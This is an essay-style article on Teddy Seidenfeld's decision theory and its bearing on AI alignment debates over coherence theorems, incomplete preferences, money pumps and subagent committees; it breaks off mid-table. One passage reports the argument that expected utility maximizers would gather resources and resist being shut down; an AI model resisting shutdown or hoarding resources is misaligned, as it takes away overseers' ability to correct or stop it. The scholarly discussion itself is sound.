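# Teddy Seidenfeld's decision theory and the AI alignment debate over coherence theorems

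## Seidenfeld's argument for giving up Completeness and keeping Independence

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of rational choice under risk. An agent that follows it gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest sum. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it did this whenever its preferences between lotteries (options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities) satisfy four axioms:

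- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same probability, never changes their ranking.

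Teddy Seidenfeld is a professor of philosophy and statistics at Carnegie Mellon University. According to his university profile, *Teddy Seidenfeld*, he and the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane have relaxed the norms of Bayesian theory so that one standard covers both individuals and groups that decide together.

In 1988 Seidenfeld argued that anyone who wants to weaken expected utility theory should give up Completeness and keep Independence. Writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, debate whether a capable AI must act as an expected utility maximizer or else waste what it values. An agent that could leave options unranked without such waste would be a counterexample, so Seidenfeld's argument bears on that debate.

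Giving up Completeness allows an agent to have preferential gaps, as well as the indifference that Completeness already permits. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that persists when one of the options is slightly improved. Suppose that an agent has no preference between a week in Rome and a week in Oslo. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to either trip will make it prefer that trip. If it still has no preference whichever trip the dollar is added to, it has a preferential gap.

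### An agent that drops Independence

In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988), Seidenfeld started from what he called a familiar argument, that the way to accommodate the paradoxes of decision theory is to abandon Independence. The best known of these paradoxes comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a 10/11 chance of five million, but prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with every probability of winning multiplied by 0.11, so holding both preferences violates Independence.

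The *Editors' Note* that followed the article in the journal *Economics and Philosophy* mentions another revision, which is to weaken "ordering", the axiom that includes Completeness. Seidenfeld argued that dropping Independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices, while at least one way of dropping ordering, the philosopher Isaac Levi's, does not.

The pattern in Allais's example also occurs with smaller sums. An agent might prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of $0 is set to zero, the first preference requires u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000), and the second requires 0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000). Multiplying the second inequality by four gives 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first.

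Now suppose the agent faces the first choice only if a chance event occurs. At the start, it can continue or exit. If it continues, it has a 25% chance of getting to choose between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and otherwise it gets nothing. If it exits, it gets a 20% chance of $3,999, which it wins on the same draws that would have won the $4,000. From the start, the plan that looks best is to continue and then gamble, which gives a 20% chance of $4,000.

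An agent without foresight adopts that plan and then abandons it. Once the 25% event has happened, the agent must choose between $3,000 and the gamble, and it prefers the $3,000. So at the start it actually had a 25% chance of $3,000, which it likes less than the exit it passed up. This assumes, here and below, that one dollar is too little to reverse its preference.

The usual remedy is backward induction. The agent works out what it would choose at the last decision point and takes that as given when making the decision before it. Philosophers call such an agent sophisticated. It knows that it would take the $3,000, so it rules out "continue, then gamble" as a plan it wouldn't carry out. It then exits, because it prefers a 20% chance of $3,999 to a 25% chance of $3,000. In effect, it gives up a dollar of prize money to stop itself from choosing later.

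That already looks bad, because "continue, then gamble" dominates the exit. It pays more when the agent wins and the same when it loses. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, goes through a tree of this shape with Allais's millions. He notes that sophisticated agents who violate Independence will sometimes choose dominated plans, turn down information and pay to lose options. But these agents can reply that a plan they would not carry out was never really available, so they have nothing to regret in passing it up.

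Seidenfeld has a different objection, which a small change to the tree illustrates. Suppose the exit also has two stages, the same 25% event and then a choice between an 80% chance of $3,999 and nothing. The agent would take the 80% chance, so exiting still amounts to a 20% chance of $3,999, and the agent still exits. Now replace that 80% chance with an amount of cash that the agent values equally. The amount must be below $3,000, because the agent prefers $3,000 to the gamble. Say it is $2,500. The agent is indifferent between the gamble and the cash, but exiting now amounts to a 25% chance of $2,500, which is worse than the 25% chance of $3,000 from continuing, so the agent continues.

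Seidenfeld's condition of sequential coherence, as Rabinowicz reports it, forbids this. A plan's admissibility (whether the agent may rationally choose it) must not change when a later choice in the plan is replaced by one the agent regards as equally good. Rabinowicz calls this condition Dynamic Substitution. It is motivated by backward induction, in which the agent replaces a later decision with its value and then considers the decision before it. If options of equal value can't be substituted for each other, knowing the value of a later decision doesn't tell the agent whether to choose a path that leads to it. Seidenfeld blames the missing Independence axiom, not backward induction.

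### An agent with two utility functions

Levi represents an agent by a set of probability and utility pairs instead of a single pair. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility among the available options under at least one pair, and the agent may choose any E-admissible option. For example, an agent might have settled probabilities but two utility functions for money, one linear and one the square root.

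| Option | Linear | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 54.77 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,200 | 50.60 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 750 | 13.693 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 800 | 12.649 |
| 20% chance of $3,999 | 799.8 | 12.648 |

The linear function favours the riskier option in both of the original choices, and the square root favours the safer one in both. The agent has no preference between $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000, and adding a dollar to either option does not create one.

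E-admissibility requires an option to come first on at least one function, which is a bit stricter than requiring that no single rival beat it on every function. Suppose the first choice also included a third option, a 90% chance of $3,400. It scores 3,060 on the linear function and about 52.5 on the square root, so it comes second on both. Neither of the other options beats it on both functions, but the agent can't choose it because it never comes first.

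This agent passes the test that the other one failed. Each of its functions ranks lotteries by expected utility and so respects Independence. If both functions give two options the same value, swapping one for the other anywhere in a plan leaves the plan's value unchanged on both. The swap that caused the trouble isn't available either. The linear function gives the 80% chance of $3,999 the same value as $3,199.20 in cash, while the square root function gives it the same value as about $2,559, so no amount of cash is exactly as good as the gamble to the agent.

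But the result is weaker than it may sound, because the two-utility agent can still end up with the same dominated plan as before. Suppose that, in the original tree, it expects to take the $3,000 later, as it is free to do. On the linear function, continuing is then worth 750 and exiting is worth 799.8, so exiting is E-admissible and the agent may exit. Exiting is worth more on that function even if the agent is unsure what it will do later, as long as it thinks there is more than a 0.4% chance that it will take the $3,000.

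So Seidenfeld's definition rules out agents for whom exchanging equals for equals changes which plans are acceptable. It does not rule out agents that choose dominated plans, and an agent with preferential gaps can choose one. In this tree, though, the agent without Independence has to exit, while the two-utility agent can always continue, which its square root function favours whatever it expects to do later. Anyone who thinks that a rational agent must never be *permitted* to pay the dollar will want a further rule for the two-utility agent, which the 1988 definition does not supply.

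### Does the test beg the question?

Edward McClennen, a philosopher who would rather give up Independence than ordering, replied in the same issue with *Ordering and Independence* (McClennen 1988). As Rabinowicz reports it, his objection is that Dynamic Substitution assumes too much. Someone who rejects Independence already denies that equals can replace equals at chance events. The agent above, for example, prefers a 25% chance of the gamble to a 25% chance of its cash equivalent. According to the objection, such a person has no clear reason to accept the same principle at points of choice.

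Seidenfeld (1988) answered with a proof, in a rejoinder printed after the comments. The proof assumes that the agent's values stay stable throughout. Two plans differ at only one decision point, where one picks *o* and the other picks *o′*, and the agent is indifferent between *o* and *o′*. If the agent is offered both plans and something worse than either, *o* and *o′* are both admissible at the later point, so by backward induction both plans are admissible at the start and the worse option is not. Ordering implies that the agent is indifferent between options that are admissible together, so it is indifferent between the two plans. Because indifference is transitive, the same holds for plans that differ by several such swaps, and ordering then requires the agent to treat all of them alike in every decision where they appear. Ordering and backward induction therefore imply Dynamic Substitution.

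Rabinowicz, in a paper whose English version dates from 1997, thinks the proof fails at its first step. Suppose one plan gives a 25% chance of reaching a gamble with an 80% chance of $3,999, and the other gives a 25% chance of $2,500 in cash, with nothing otherwise. At the later point, the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the cash. But at the start it prefers the first plan's overall 20% chance of $3,999 to the second's 25% chance of $2,500, so only the first plan is admissible.

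This assumes that the agent will stick to a plan it has begun unless something better comes up. Seidenfeld appears not to accept that, and Rabinowicz tries two other readings. On the first, the agent should treat its own future choice between equals as a coin toss. It then cannot count on completing either plan, so neither is feasible and the proof fails again. On the second, a plan is feasible if the agent *might* complete it, and its value is whatever the agent can expect after starting it. Both plans then come to a 10% chance of $3,999 plus a 12.5% chance of $2,500, so both are admissible and the opening step goes through. But the value of a plan now depends on what other options are available. If the gamble is removed from the later choice, the cash plan drops to a 25% chance of $2,500. Rabinowicz argues that when values shift in this way, the agent has no reason to obey the ordering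 condition that the rest of the proof needs.

The exchange continued in *Theory and Decision*. In *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, Seidenfeld (2000) considered an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries but prefers a half-and-half mixture containing one to the same mixture containing the other. He used tiebreak rules to show that, under backward induction, the agent must stop being indifferent at some decision points, so its preferences are not stable in the sense the proof requires. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz (2000) tried to answer this by clarifying what stability means. In a further reply, *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*, Seidenfeld (2000) constructed two acts that are both admissible in one sequential decision although the agent strictly prefers one of them.

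Both sides agree that an agent without Independence violates Dynamic Substitution. They disagree about whether this is a fault, and the answer seems to depend on how an agent may break ties. An agent that breaks a later tie in favour of its original plan lets the past influence a present choice, though only when nothing else decides it. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, similarly argues that the critical issue is how to model future choices between "indifferent" branches, and that Seidenfeld's argument, understood this way, is much more persuasive than its critics allowed. Steele also considers how one might still resist the argument.

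McClennen's positive proposal, resolute choice, gives the past much more weight than that. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the outset and then follows it, adjusting its later preferences to fit. In the example it continues, and if the 25% event occurs it takes the gamble, even though it would have chosen the $3,000 if it had faced the same two options without that history. It gets its 20% chance of $4,000 and never pays the dollar. Resolute choice gives up separability, the assumption that a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach and not on options it has already passed up. Peter Hammond, the third participant in the 1988 discussion, opposed any weakening of expected utility theory.

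Resolute choice does solve the problem for an agent who drops Independence, but a two-utility agent can also settle on an undominated plan and carry it out. Giving up separability therefore removes Seidenfeld's reason for thinking it worse to drop Independence than Completeness, without giving McClennen a reason to think it better.

### Money pumps against ambiguity aversion

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) strengthens one half of Seidenfeld's case. It cites his 1988 article for an important result about agents that have complete preferences but dislike bets on poorly understood odds. If such agents reason by strong backward induction, they end up with a lottery that they regarded from the start as worse than something they could have guaranteed. Seidenfeld's proof needs lotteries with externally given probabilities and a few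 structural conditions, which Elga and Gustafsson do without.

Their agent would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on drawing red from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. It would also rather bet against heads than against red. Suppose it learns that exactly one of the two, heads or red, came true. A bet against heads now pays exactly when a bet on red does, and a bet against red pays exactly when a bet on heads does. If the agent still prefers betting against heads to betting against red, it must now prefer betting on red to betting on heads, which reverses its original preference. If it doesn't, it now finds betting against red at least as good as betting against heads. Had it learned instead that both or neither came true, bets on heads and red would pay alike, as would bets against them, and it would be indifferent within each pair. So there is always a coin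 bet that the agent now prefers to an urn bet, even though it will find the urn bet at least as good whatever it learns.

In the pump, the agent starts with the coin bet and a small penalty. It can accept a second penalty to end the offers, or wait to hear whether the coin and the ball agree, after which somebody will offer it the urn bet in exchange. It foresees that it would accept that trade. It currently prefers the coin bet, even with two penalties, to the urn bet, so it takes the second penalty. If it had turned down every offer, it would have kept the coin bet with only one penalty. This pump has the same structure as the one-dollar exit, but with news in place of a lottery.

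The argument assumes that possibilities the agent has ruled out no longer affect its preferences. It also assumes that the agent expects to choose rationally, but only at points it can reach without having already chosen irrationally. Standard backward induction assumes rational choices even after a mistake, which many find dubious. A variant of the pump works against agents with no foresight. The argument does not apply to resolute agents.

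None of this supports the other half of Seidenfeld's thesis, that incomplete preferences are safer. Elga and Gustafsson point out that Gustafsson has argued elsewhere that incomplete preferences are also open to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes that argument when he claims that there are no coherence theorems. Elga and Gustafsson also concede that exploitability could count as a mark of irrationality only if a companion result showed that agents with suitable preferences avoid exploitation.

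### The case for dropping Independence instead

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, recommends giving up Independence and keeping Completeness. It compares Independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from the other postulates before finding that consistent geometries exist without it. It calls the other three axioms, including Completeness, "relatively uncontroversial". The post discusses Hammond and McClennen on money pumps but not Seidenfeld, so it is relevant to his question but does not respond to him.

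Its main argument is that Hammond's result does not imply that an agent needs Independence to avoid exploitation. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy Independence if it follows through on its plans and its choices depend only on what is still possible. But an agent can follow through on its plans and give up the second condition, also called separability. This is McClennen's resolute choice, and it works as a reply to Hammond.

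But the post also says that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps because they never form a plan that they will later abandon. This is hard to accept. Suppose the agent from the worked example has a ticket for a 20% chance of $4,000, and knows that if the 25% event occurs, someone will offer it $3,000 for the ticket. It is then offered aguarantee that this won't happen, in exchange for a dollar off the prize. The agent accepts, though it could have kept the original ticket by declining both offers. The post grants that a sophisticated agent's plan may be dominated from the initial standpoint, so the disagreement may be partly over what to call a money pump. But this case fits the usual definition, because the agent ends up with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have kept.

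The post also notes that rank-dependent utility, cumulative prospect theory and several other theories all relax Independence, and it takes this convergence as a sign that the axiom is too strong. The same reasoning counts against Completeness, which Levi relaxed in 1980 and the economist Truman Bewley relaxed in 1986.

The post's favoured replacement comes from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters, in which an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. This means maximizing expected log wealth when gains and losses multiply, and expected wealth when they add up. An agent that always maximizes expected log wealth satisfies Independence, so a violation can only come from changing the function to suit the gamble. The post also says that an agent without Independence can still order all its options by a single function, but this relies on a theorem of the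 economist Gérard Debreu that assumes Completeness, the axiom Seidenfeld would give up. The post introduces Completeness without defending it.

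## Thornley's claim that there are no coherence theorems

Gustafsson's argument against incomplete preferences bears on a common inference about what advanced AI will be like. Elliott Thornley reconstructed and attacked that inference in *There are no coherence theorems*, which he posted to the AI Alignment Forum in February 2023 under the initials EJT. It runs as follows:

1. There are coherence theorems, according to which any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
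2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So such agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers who make the argument often add that expected utility maximizers would tend to gather resources and resist being shut down.

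Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the coherence argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He wrote that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that if your behaviour doesn't fit expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot".

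Thornley's post does not mention Seidenfeld, but the first premise applies to the incomplete preferences that Seidenfeld defends. No single utility function represents an agent with preferential gaps, so if the premise is true, such an agent always risks waste.

### What the theorems prove

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which expected utility can represent an agent's preferences, and these conditions rule out preferential gaps. The agent in the earlier example has a gap between the trips to Rome and Oslo. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, Rome and Rome plus a dollar would both have the same utility as Oslo, and so as each other. But the agent prefers Rome plus a dollar to Rome, so no utility function can represent its preferences. It doesn't follow that the agent will lose anything. Thornley points out that dominated strategies don't appear in the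 theorem.

According to the complete class theorem, a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences over actions in each set of circumstances are complete and transitive.

In a Dutch book argument, an agent whose degrees of belief violate the probability axioms will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Such arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The agent with two utility functions in the earlier example had settled probabilities, so it could satisfy the axioms and still have preferential gaps.

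Several commenters objected to the post's definition of a coherence theorem. One compared the post's claim to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Another preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, on which a coherence theorem shows that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency. Many theorems meet that definition. Thornley replied that people can use the term however they like, but that any reading which makes the first premise true also makes that premise too weak to support the conclusion. This seems right, though his title was bound to cause the misunderstanding.

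Another complaint was that nobody believes the strong claim Thornley attacks, since a very powerful AI could violate the axioms in some trivial matter that never comes up. He answered that he is attacking a weaker claim, that every agent expected utility can't represent would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. He thinks this claim is false as well as unproved, and bases his argument on how an agent with preferential gaps can respond to a money pump.

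### The money pump against Completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the basic pump in 1997. It has three options: A, B, and A−, a slightly worse version of A. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. Here A is the Rome trip, B is the Oslo trip, and A− is the Rome trip minus a dollar.

The agent starts with Rome and knows that it will be able to swap Rome for Oslo and then Oslo for Rome minus a dollar. Its preferences permit both swaps. If it makes both, it ends up with Rome minus a dollar when it could have kept Rome.

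But its preferences don't require either swap. The agent could keep Rome at the first step or Oslo at the second, so the pump is non-forcing. An agent that tossed a coin at each step would still lose the dollar a quarter of the time.

Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up Rome for Oslo, it refuses Rome minus a dollar and keeps Oslo. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between Oslo and Rome minus a dollar.

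Thornley offers a proof that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what it will be offered, and that it can reason by backward induction. Suppose the agent passes up A to choose between B and C. Since it can see ahead, it does this only if at least one of them is not worse than A. Now suppose the policy forbids B and leaves only C, although the agent prefers B to C. The policy forbids B only if the agent prefers A to B, and by transitivity it then also prefers A to C. Both options are therefore worse than A, so the agent would not have passed up A.

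Transitivity is essential here. If an agent preferred A to B and B to C but had a gap between A and C, then after passing up A it would have to take C over B, against its preference. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate Transitivity if it obeys the Never Worse Principle, which tells an agent not to disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. Thornley would have to reject either that principle or the paper's argument.

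The need for foresight is less of a problem. In a series of swaps where the agent can always keep what it has, memory is enough to prevent it from ending up with something worse than an option it has held or declined. Foresight matters when options disappear. Suppose the agent passes up Rome, then passes up Oslo, and is left with a choice between Rome minus a dollar and Oslo minus a dollar. The policy forbids both. An agent that had foreseen this would have taken Oslo. Thornley attributes losses of this kind to ignorance, and an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake.

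Chance events are also a problem for the policy. Suppose an agent passes up $50 for an even chance of $200, and loses. If someone then offers it $49, the original policy forbids it to accept. When a commenter raised a similar case, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

The policy needs another fix, because it only considers options the agent has already turned down. Suppose the agent can either take Rome minus a dollar now or go on to a choice between Rome and Oslo. If it expects to pick Oslo, it has no preference between going on and taking Rome minus a dollar. It hasn't turned anything down yet, so the policy lets it take Rome minus a dollar even though it could have had Rome. The two-utility agent had the same problem with the one-dollar exit.

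To avoid it, the agent must also consider the options its present choice would rule out. It can do this by choosing, at the start, a plan that no other available plan beats, and then following it. For the two-utility agent, such a plan never conflicts with a later preference, even when chance events occur along the way. If the agent later preferred to depart from the plan, both of its utility functions would rank the departure higher. Because each function satisfies Independence, both would have ranked the amended plan higher from the start. The agent that violates Independence has no such guarantee. Its best plan was to continue and then gamble, but when the time came it preferred the $3,000.

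This supports Seidenfeld's view that giving up Independence is the worse choice. Both agents can escape by sticking to a plan, but only the agent that gives up Independence ever has to override a present preference to do so.

### Gustafsson's forcing version

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) grants that the two-swap pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the agent might keep Oslo. He uses it as a step towards a forcing pump.

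Gustafsson first uses separability to argue that the second swap can't be irrational, since Rome is no longer available and the agent has no reason to avoid Rome minus a dollar. Yet making both swaps is irrational, because the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson assumes that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are already irrational. The first swap must then be the irrational choice. He also assumes that whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent would go on to keep Oslo.

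The result is a rule of precaution: take A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B, unless you prefer B to A−. Now suppose the agent has Rome and knows that it will face up to four choices, with the sequence ending as soon as it accepts an offer:

1. Take Rome minus $1, or go on.
2. Take Rome minus $2, or go on.
3. Take Oslo, or go on.
4. Take Oslo minus $1, or keep Rome.

Assume that these small deductions don't close the gap between the trips. At the fourth choice, either option is permissible. At the third, going on would risk ending up with Oslo minus a dollar, so precaution requires the agent to take Oslo. The second choice is therefore between Rome minus $2 and Oslo, and again either is permissible. At the first choice, going on would risk ending up with Rome minus $2, so precaution requires the agent to take Rome minus $1. The agent has to pay a dollar, although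 it could have kept Rome by declining every offer.

Under Thornley's policy, the agent would refuse Oslo minus $1 at the fourth choice, because it has already turned down Oslo. It can therefore safely go on at the third choice. At the second choice, it would refuse Rome minus $2, because it has already turned down Rome minus $1. So it needs no precautions at the first choice, and it can end up with either Rome or Oslo at full value.

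Gustafsson could reply that the policy violates separability, since it makes the agent's choice depend on options that are no longer available. But Thornley points out that Gustafsson needs a premise about which choices are rational, because he wants to show that rationality requires complete preferences, whereas a forecast about AI needs a premise about behaviour. The forecast depends on the assumption that what advanced agents are disposed to choose won't depend on parts of the decision tree they can no longer reach. That assumption is false if even one advanced agent follows the policy, and an agent with preferential gaps has good reason to follow it. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, similarly asks why Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences should assume that the agent has no memory.

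Gustafsson considers a policy close to Thornley's, which he calls the Conservative Approach. Under this policy, you follow a plan you have adopted unless you prefer to depart from it. He accepts that his argument for Completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he objects that the requirement is hard to justify. When the agent reaches the fourth choice, the offer of Oslo is gone and its loss is a sunk cost, so he asks why it would be irrational to take Oslo minus a dollar.

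Perhaps it wouldn't be, but Gustafsson also says that the Conservative Approach doesn't violate separability unless someone treats it as a requirement of rationality. An AI could therefore follow it as a reliable habit and keep its dollar without choosing irrationally at the later steps. The AI would still violate Gustafsson's rule of precaution by going on, even if it were certain that it would stick to the plan. It's hard to see why an AI developer, or the AI itself, would want to correct a habit that costs the AI no money.

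Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume Completeness, and so give no reason to expect an agent with incomplete preferences to satisfy those axioms. This is too strong, because Gustafsson notes that one of his pumps does not need Completeness. It works against agents that prefer A to B but prefer a mixture containing B to the same mixture with A in place of B. The agent without Independence in the earlier example has preferences of this kind. Thornley's policy doesn't protect that agent, because the agent strictly prefers the option that departs from its plan.

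### Would an advanced AI have complete preferences anyway?

An AI might have complete preferences even if no money pump forces it to. One commenter on Thornley's post found Completeness quite reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Another suggested three: a system that would need too many resources to rank every possible trade, one that imitates human values and inherits their gaps, and one that has learned to take a default action in unfamiliar situations.

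The first example is weaker than it looks. Gustafsson compares a preference to a calculator's ability to add. Just as the calculator doesn't store every sum, an agent with complete preferences needn't store every ranking, as long as it has a procedure that would produce one. In the third example, if the system takes its default over every alternative, however much the alternative improves, it could simply have a strong preference for the default. Imitating human values seems the most plausible route to preferential gaps, if humans do have them.

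Another commenter argued that an advanced AI would think harder about an important choice until it found out which option it valued more. On this view, it would be strange for the AI to choose at random between A and B, and between B and an improved A, while always choosing the improved A over A. This is a reasonable guess if the AI has a settled standard for comparing the options. Without one, more thought might just confirm that neither is better.

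Some commenters objected that decision theory is only about external behaviour, and that an agent following Thornley's policy will eventually look as if it has complete preferences. Thornley replied that one can't predict anything from behaviour alone without specifying what the agent's preferences are about. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades.

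Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, reached a similarly sceptical conclusion with a different argument. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), he divides the case for expected utility into two claims. The first is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms can be exploited, and the second is that advanced AI will not be exploitable.

He rejects the first because of Continuity. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, a 0.1% risk, or any other risk above zero. This violates Continuity, but the agent gets something for its penny each time, so the loss is not guaranteed. He is closer to Gustafsson on Completeness. He suspects that the money pump succeeds for his purpose of modeling how AI behaves, though he doesn't argue for this in detail.

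Bales disputes the second claim, arguing that complete immunity to exploitation may not be worth the effort. Company boards vote by majority and can therefore have cyclic preferences, yet competition has not eliminated them. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then their board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. He adds that real exploiters tend to use force, fraud or better information, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against these. Effort spent on removing every inconsistency could instead go into, say, making the system better at finance.

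Bales himself says the comparison with boards is only suggestive, since a board is a group of people and not a single trained system. He still expects training to push AI towards avoiding exploitation, especially in situations it is likely to face. But if Thornley's policy works, an agent with preferential gaps can respond to that pressure by learning the policy and keep its gaps.

### Can choices reveal a preferential gap?

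Asking an AI system to choose is not enough to find out whether its preferences are incomplete. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that defenders of Completeness have often appealed to the fact that "people, in the end, make choices". But an agent with a preferential gap also picks something when it has to. If it picks Rome half the time and Oslo half the time, it could have a gap or be indifferent. The same paper points out that Leonard Savage discussed this difficulty in 1954.

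A tester can look for a preferential gap by adding a dollar to one option, but must allow for noise. Suppose an agent has an ordinary utility function but chooses somewhat randomly, with probabilities that depend only on the difference in utility between the options. If it picks Rome and Oslo equally often, they have equal utility, so it should pick Rome plus a dollar over Oslo exactly as often as over Rome. If it picks Rome plus a dollar over Rome 99% of the time but over Oslo only 50% of the time, this model is wrong. A preferential gap would explain the pattern, but so would a utility maximizer whose choices are noisier when the options are harder to compare because they are unlike each other. These three frequencies aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

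A test that only collects forced choices and then fits one utility to each option can't detect the difference either. The fitted model assumes Completeness, so the test will record a gap as a near tie.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) proposes a different criterion, on which an agent's preferences are complete if its choices don't vary over time or with irrelevant details. To the objection that such variation is just random fluctuation around complete preferences, the paper replies that people's choices also shift systematically with how the options are presented. These shifts are good evidence against a fixed ranking with a little noise. But an agent that always picks whichever trip it hears about first might be indifferent between them, so a tester would still need to add the dollar.

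Even the dollar test depends on assumptions about the agent. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. For an agent that follows Thornley's policy, the tester would also have to present each choice as a new one, because the agent might choose Rome minus a dollar over Oslo in a new choice but would refuse it after giving up Rome.

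## Wentworth's subagents and Seidenfeld's results on shared preferences

Thornley's policy requires an agent to remember what it has turned down. In his 2019 post "Why Subagents?", the alignment researcher John Wentworth described an agent with incomplete preferences that needs no memory. It keeps what it has unless offered something it prefers. Suppose its favorite pizza has both pepperoni and mushrooms, its least favorite is plain, and it has no preference between pepperoni alone and mushrooms alone. If it has one of the single-topping pizzas, it won't trade it for the other.

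A committee would behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, another wanted mushrooms, and either could veto a trade. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. Each member gives every option a score, and the committee prefers one option to another if no member scores it lower and at least one scores it higher. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizza agent.

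Wentworth's main example was a financial market. A market has no obvious waste, but it has no utility function of its own because its final holdings depend on how wealth has moved between traders. The post covered only options without risk. Wentworth guessed that committees of Bayesian utility maximizers, each with its own probabilities, could represent systems that face uncertainty, but called this a wide-open problem.

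### Members with different beliefs

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had already proved a closely related theorem in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995). Neither of Wentworth's posts on subagents mentions Seidenfeld in its main text.

The theorem is about "horse lotteries", which pay out a different lottery depending on the state of the world. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gets an even chance of $10 or $20 if the Republicans win the next presidential election, and otherwise a 25% chance of $5 and a 75% chance of $10. The odds inside each lottery are fixed, but the agent must judge how likely a Republican win is.

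The first axiom requires strict preference to be transitive and forbids preferring an option to itself, but it does not require Completeness. The second axiom is Independence. The third replaces Continuity, which is too strict for agents with preferential gaps. For example, suppose every member of a committee gives the worst prize a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, and that for every number in between, some member gives a third prize that utility. All the members prefer the third prize to the worst one. Continuity then implies that they all prefer it to some gamble between the best prize and the worst. But however small the gamble's chance of the best prize, some member values the third prize less than the gamble. The replacement axiom only constrains preferences in the limit. If each option in one sequence is worse than its counterpart in another, and the second sequence approaches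 something worse than some option N, then the first must also approach something worse than N.

If an agent satisfies these axioms, a set of utility functions can represent its preferences. The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. (Lotteries with infinitely many prizes need extra care.) Two more axioms limit how much a prize's value can depend on the state in which the agent receives it. If the agent satisfies these too, a set of probability and utility pairs represents its preferences.

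The members can therefore disagree about facts as well as values, which is the theorem's main addition to Wentworth's picture. When an event occurs, each member updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the updated pairs of probabilities and utilities fit the agent's new preferences.

The theorem doesn't quite prove Wentworth's conjecture, because Seidenfeld and colleagues assume Independence, whereas Wentworth hoped to derive a committee from the absence of waste. They also do not claim that the pairs are the agent's real beliefs and values. The theorem describes preferences, so it doesn't specify what the agent does when the committee's members disagree. Wentworth's veto is one possible rule, and Levi's E-admissibility is another.

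### A contract between the members

Wentworth later gave up the argument for committees. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had pointed out that the members could make deals with each other. Wentworth and David Lorell worked this out in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), with themselves as the committee and these utilities for pizza:

| Member | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
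|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

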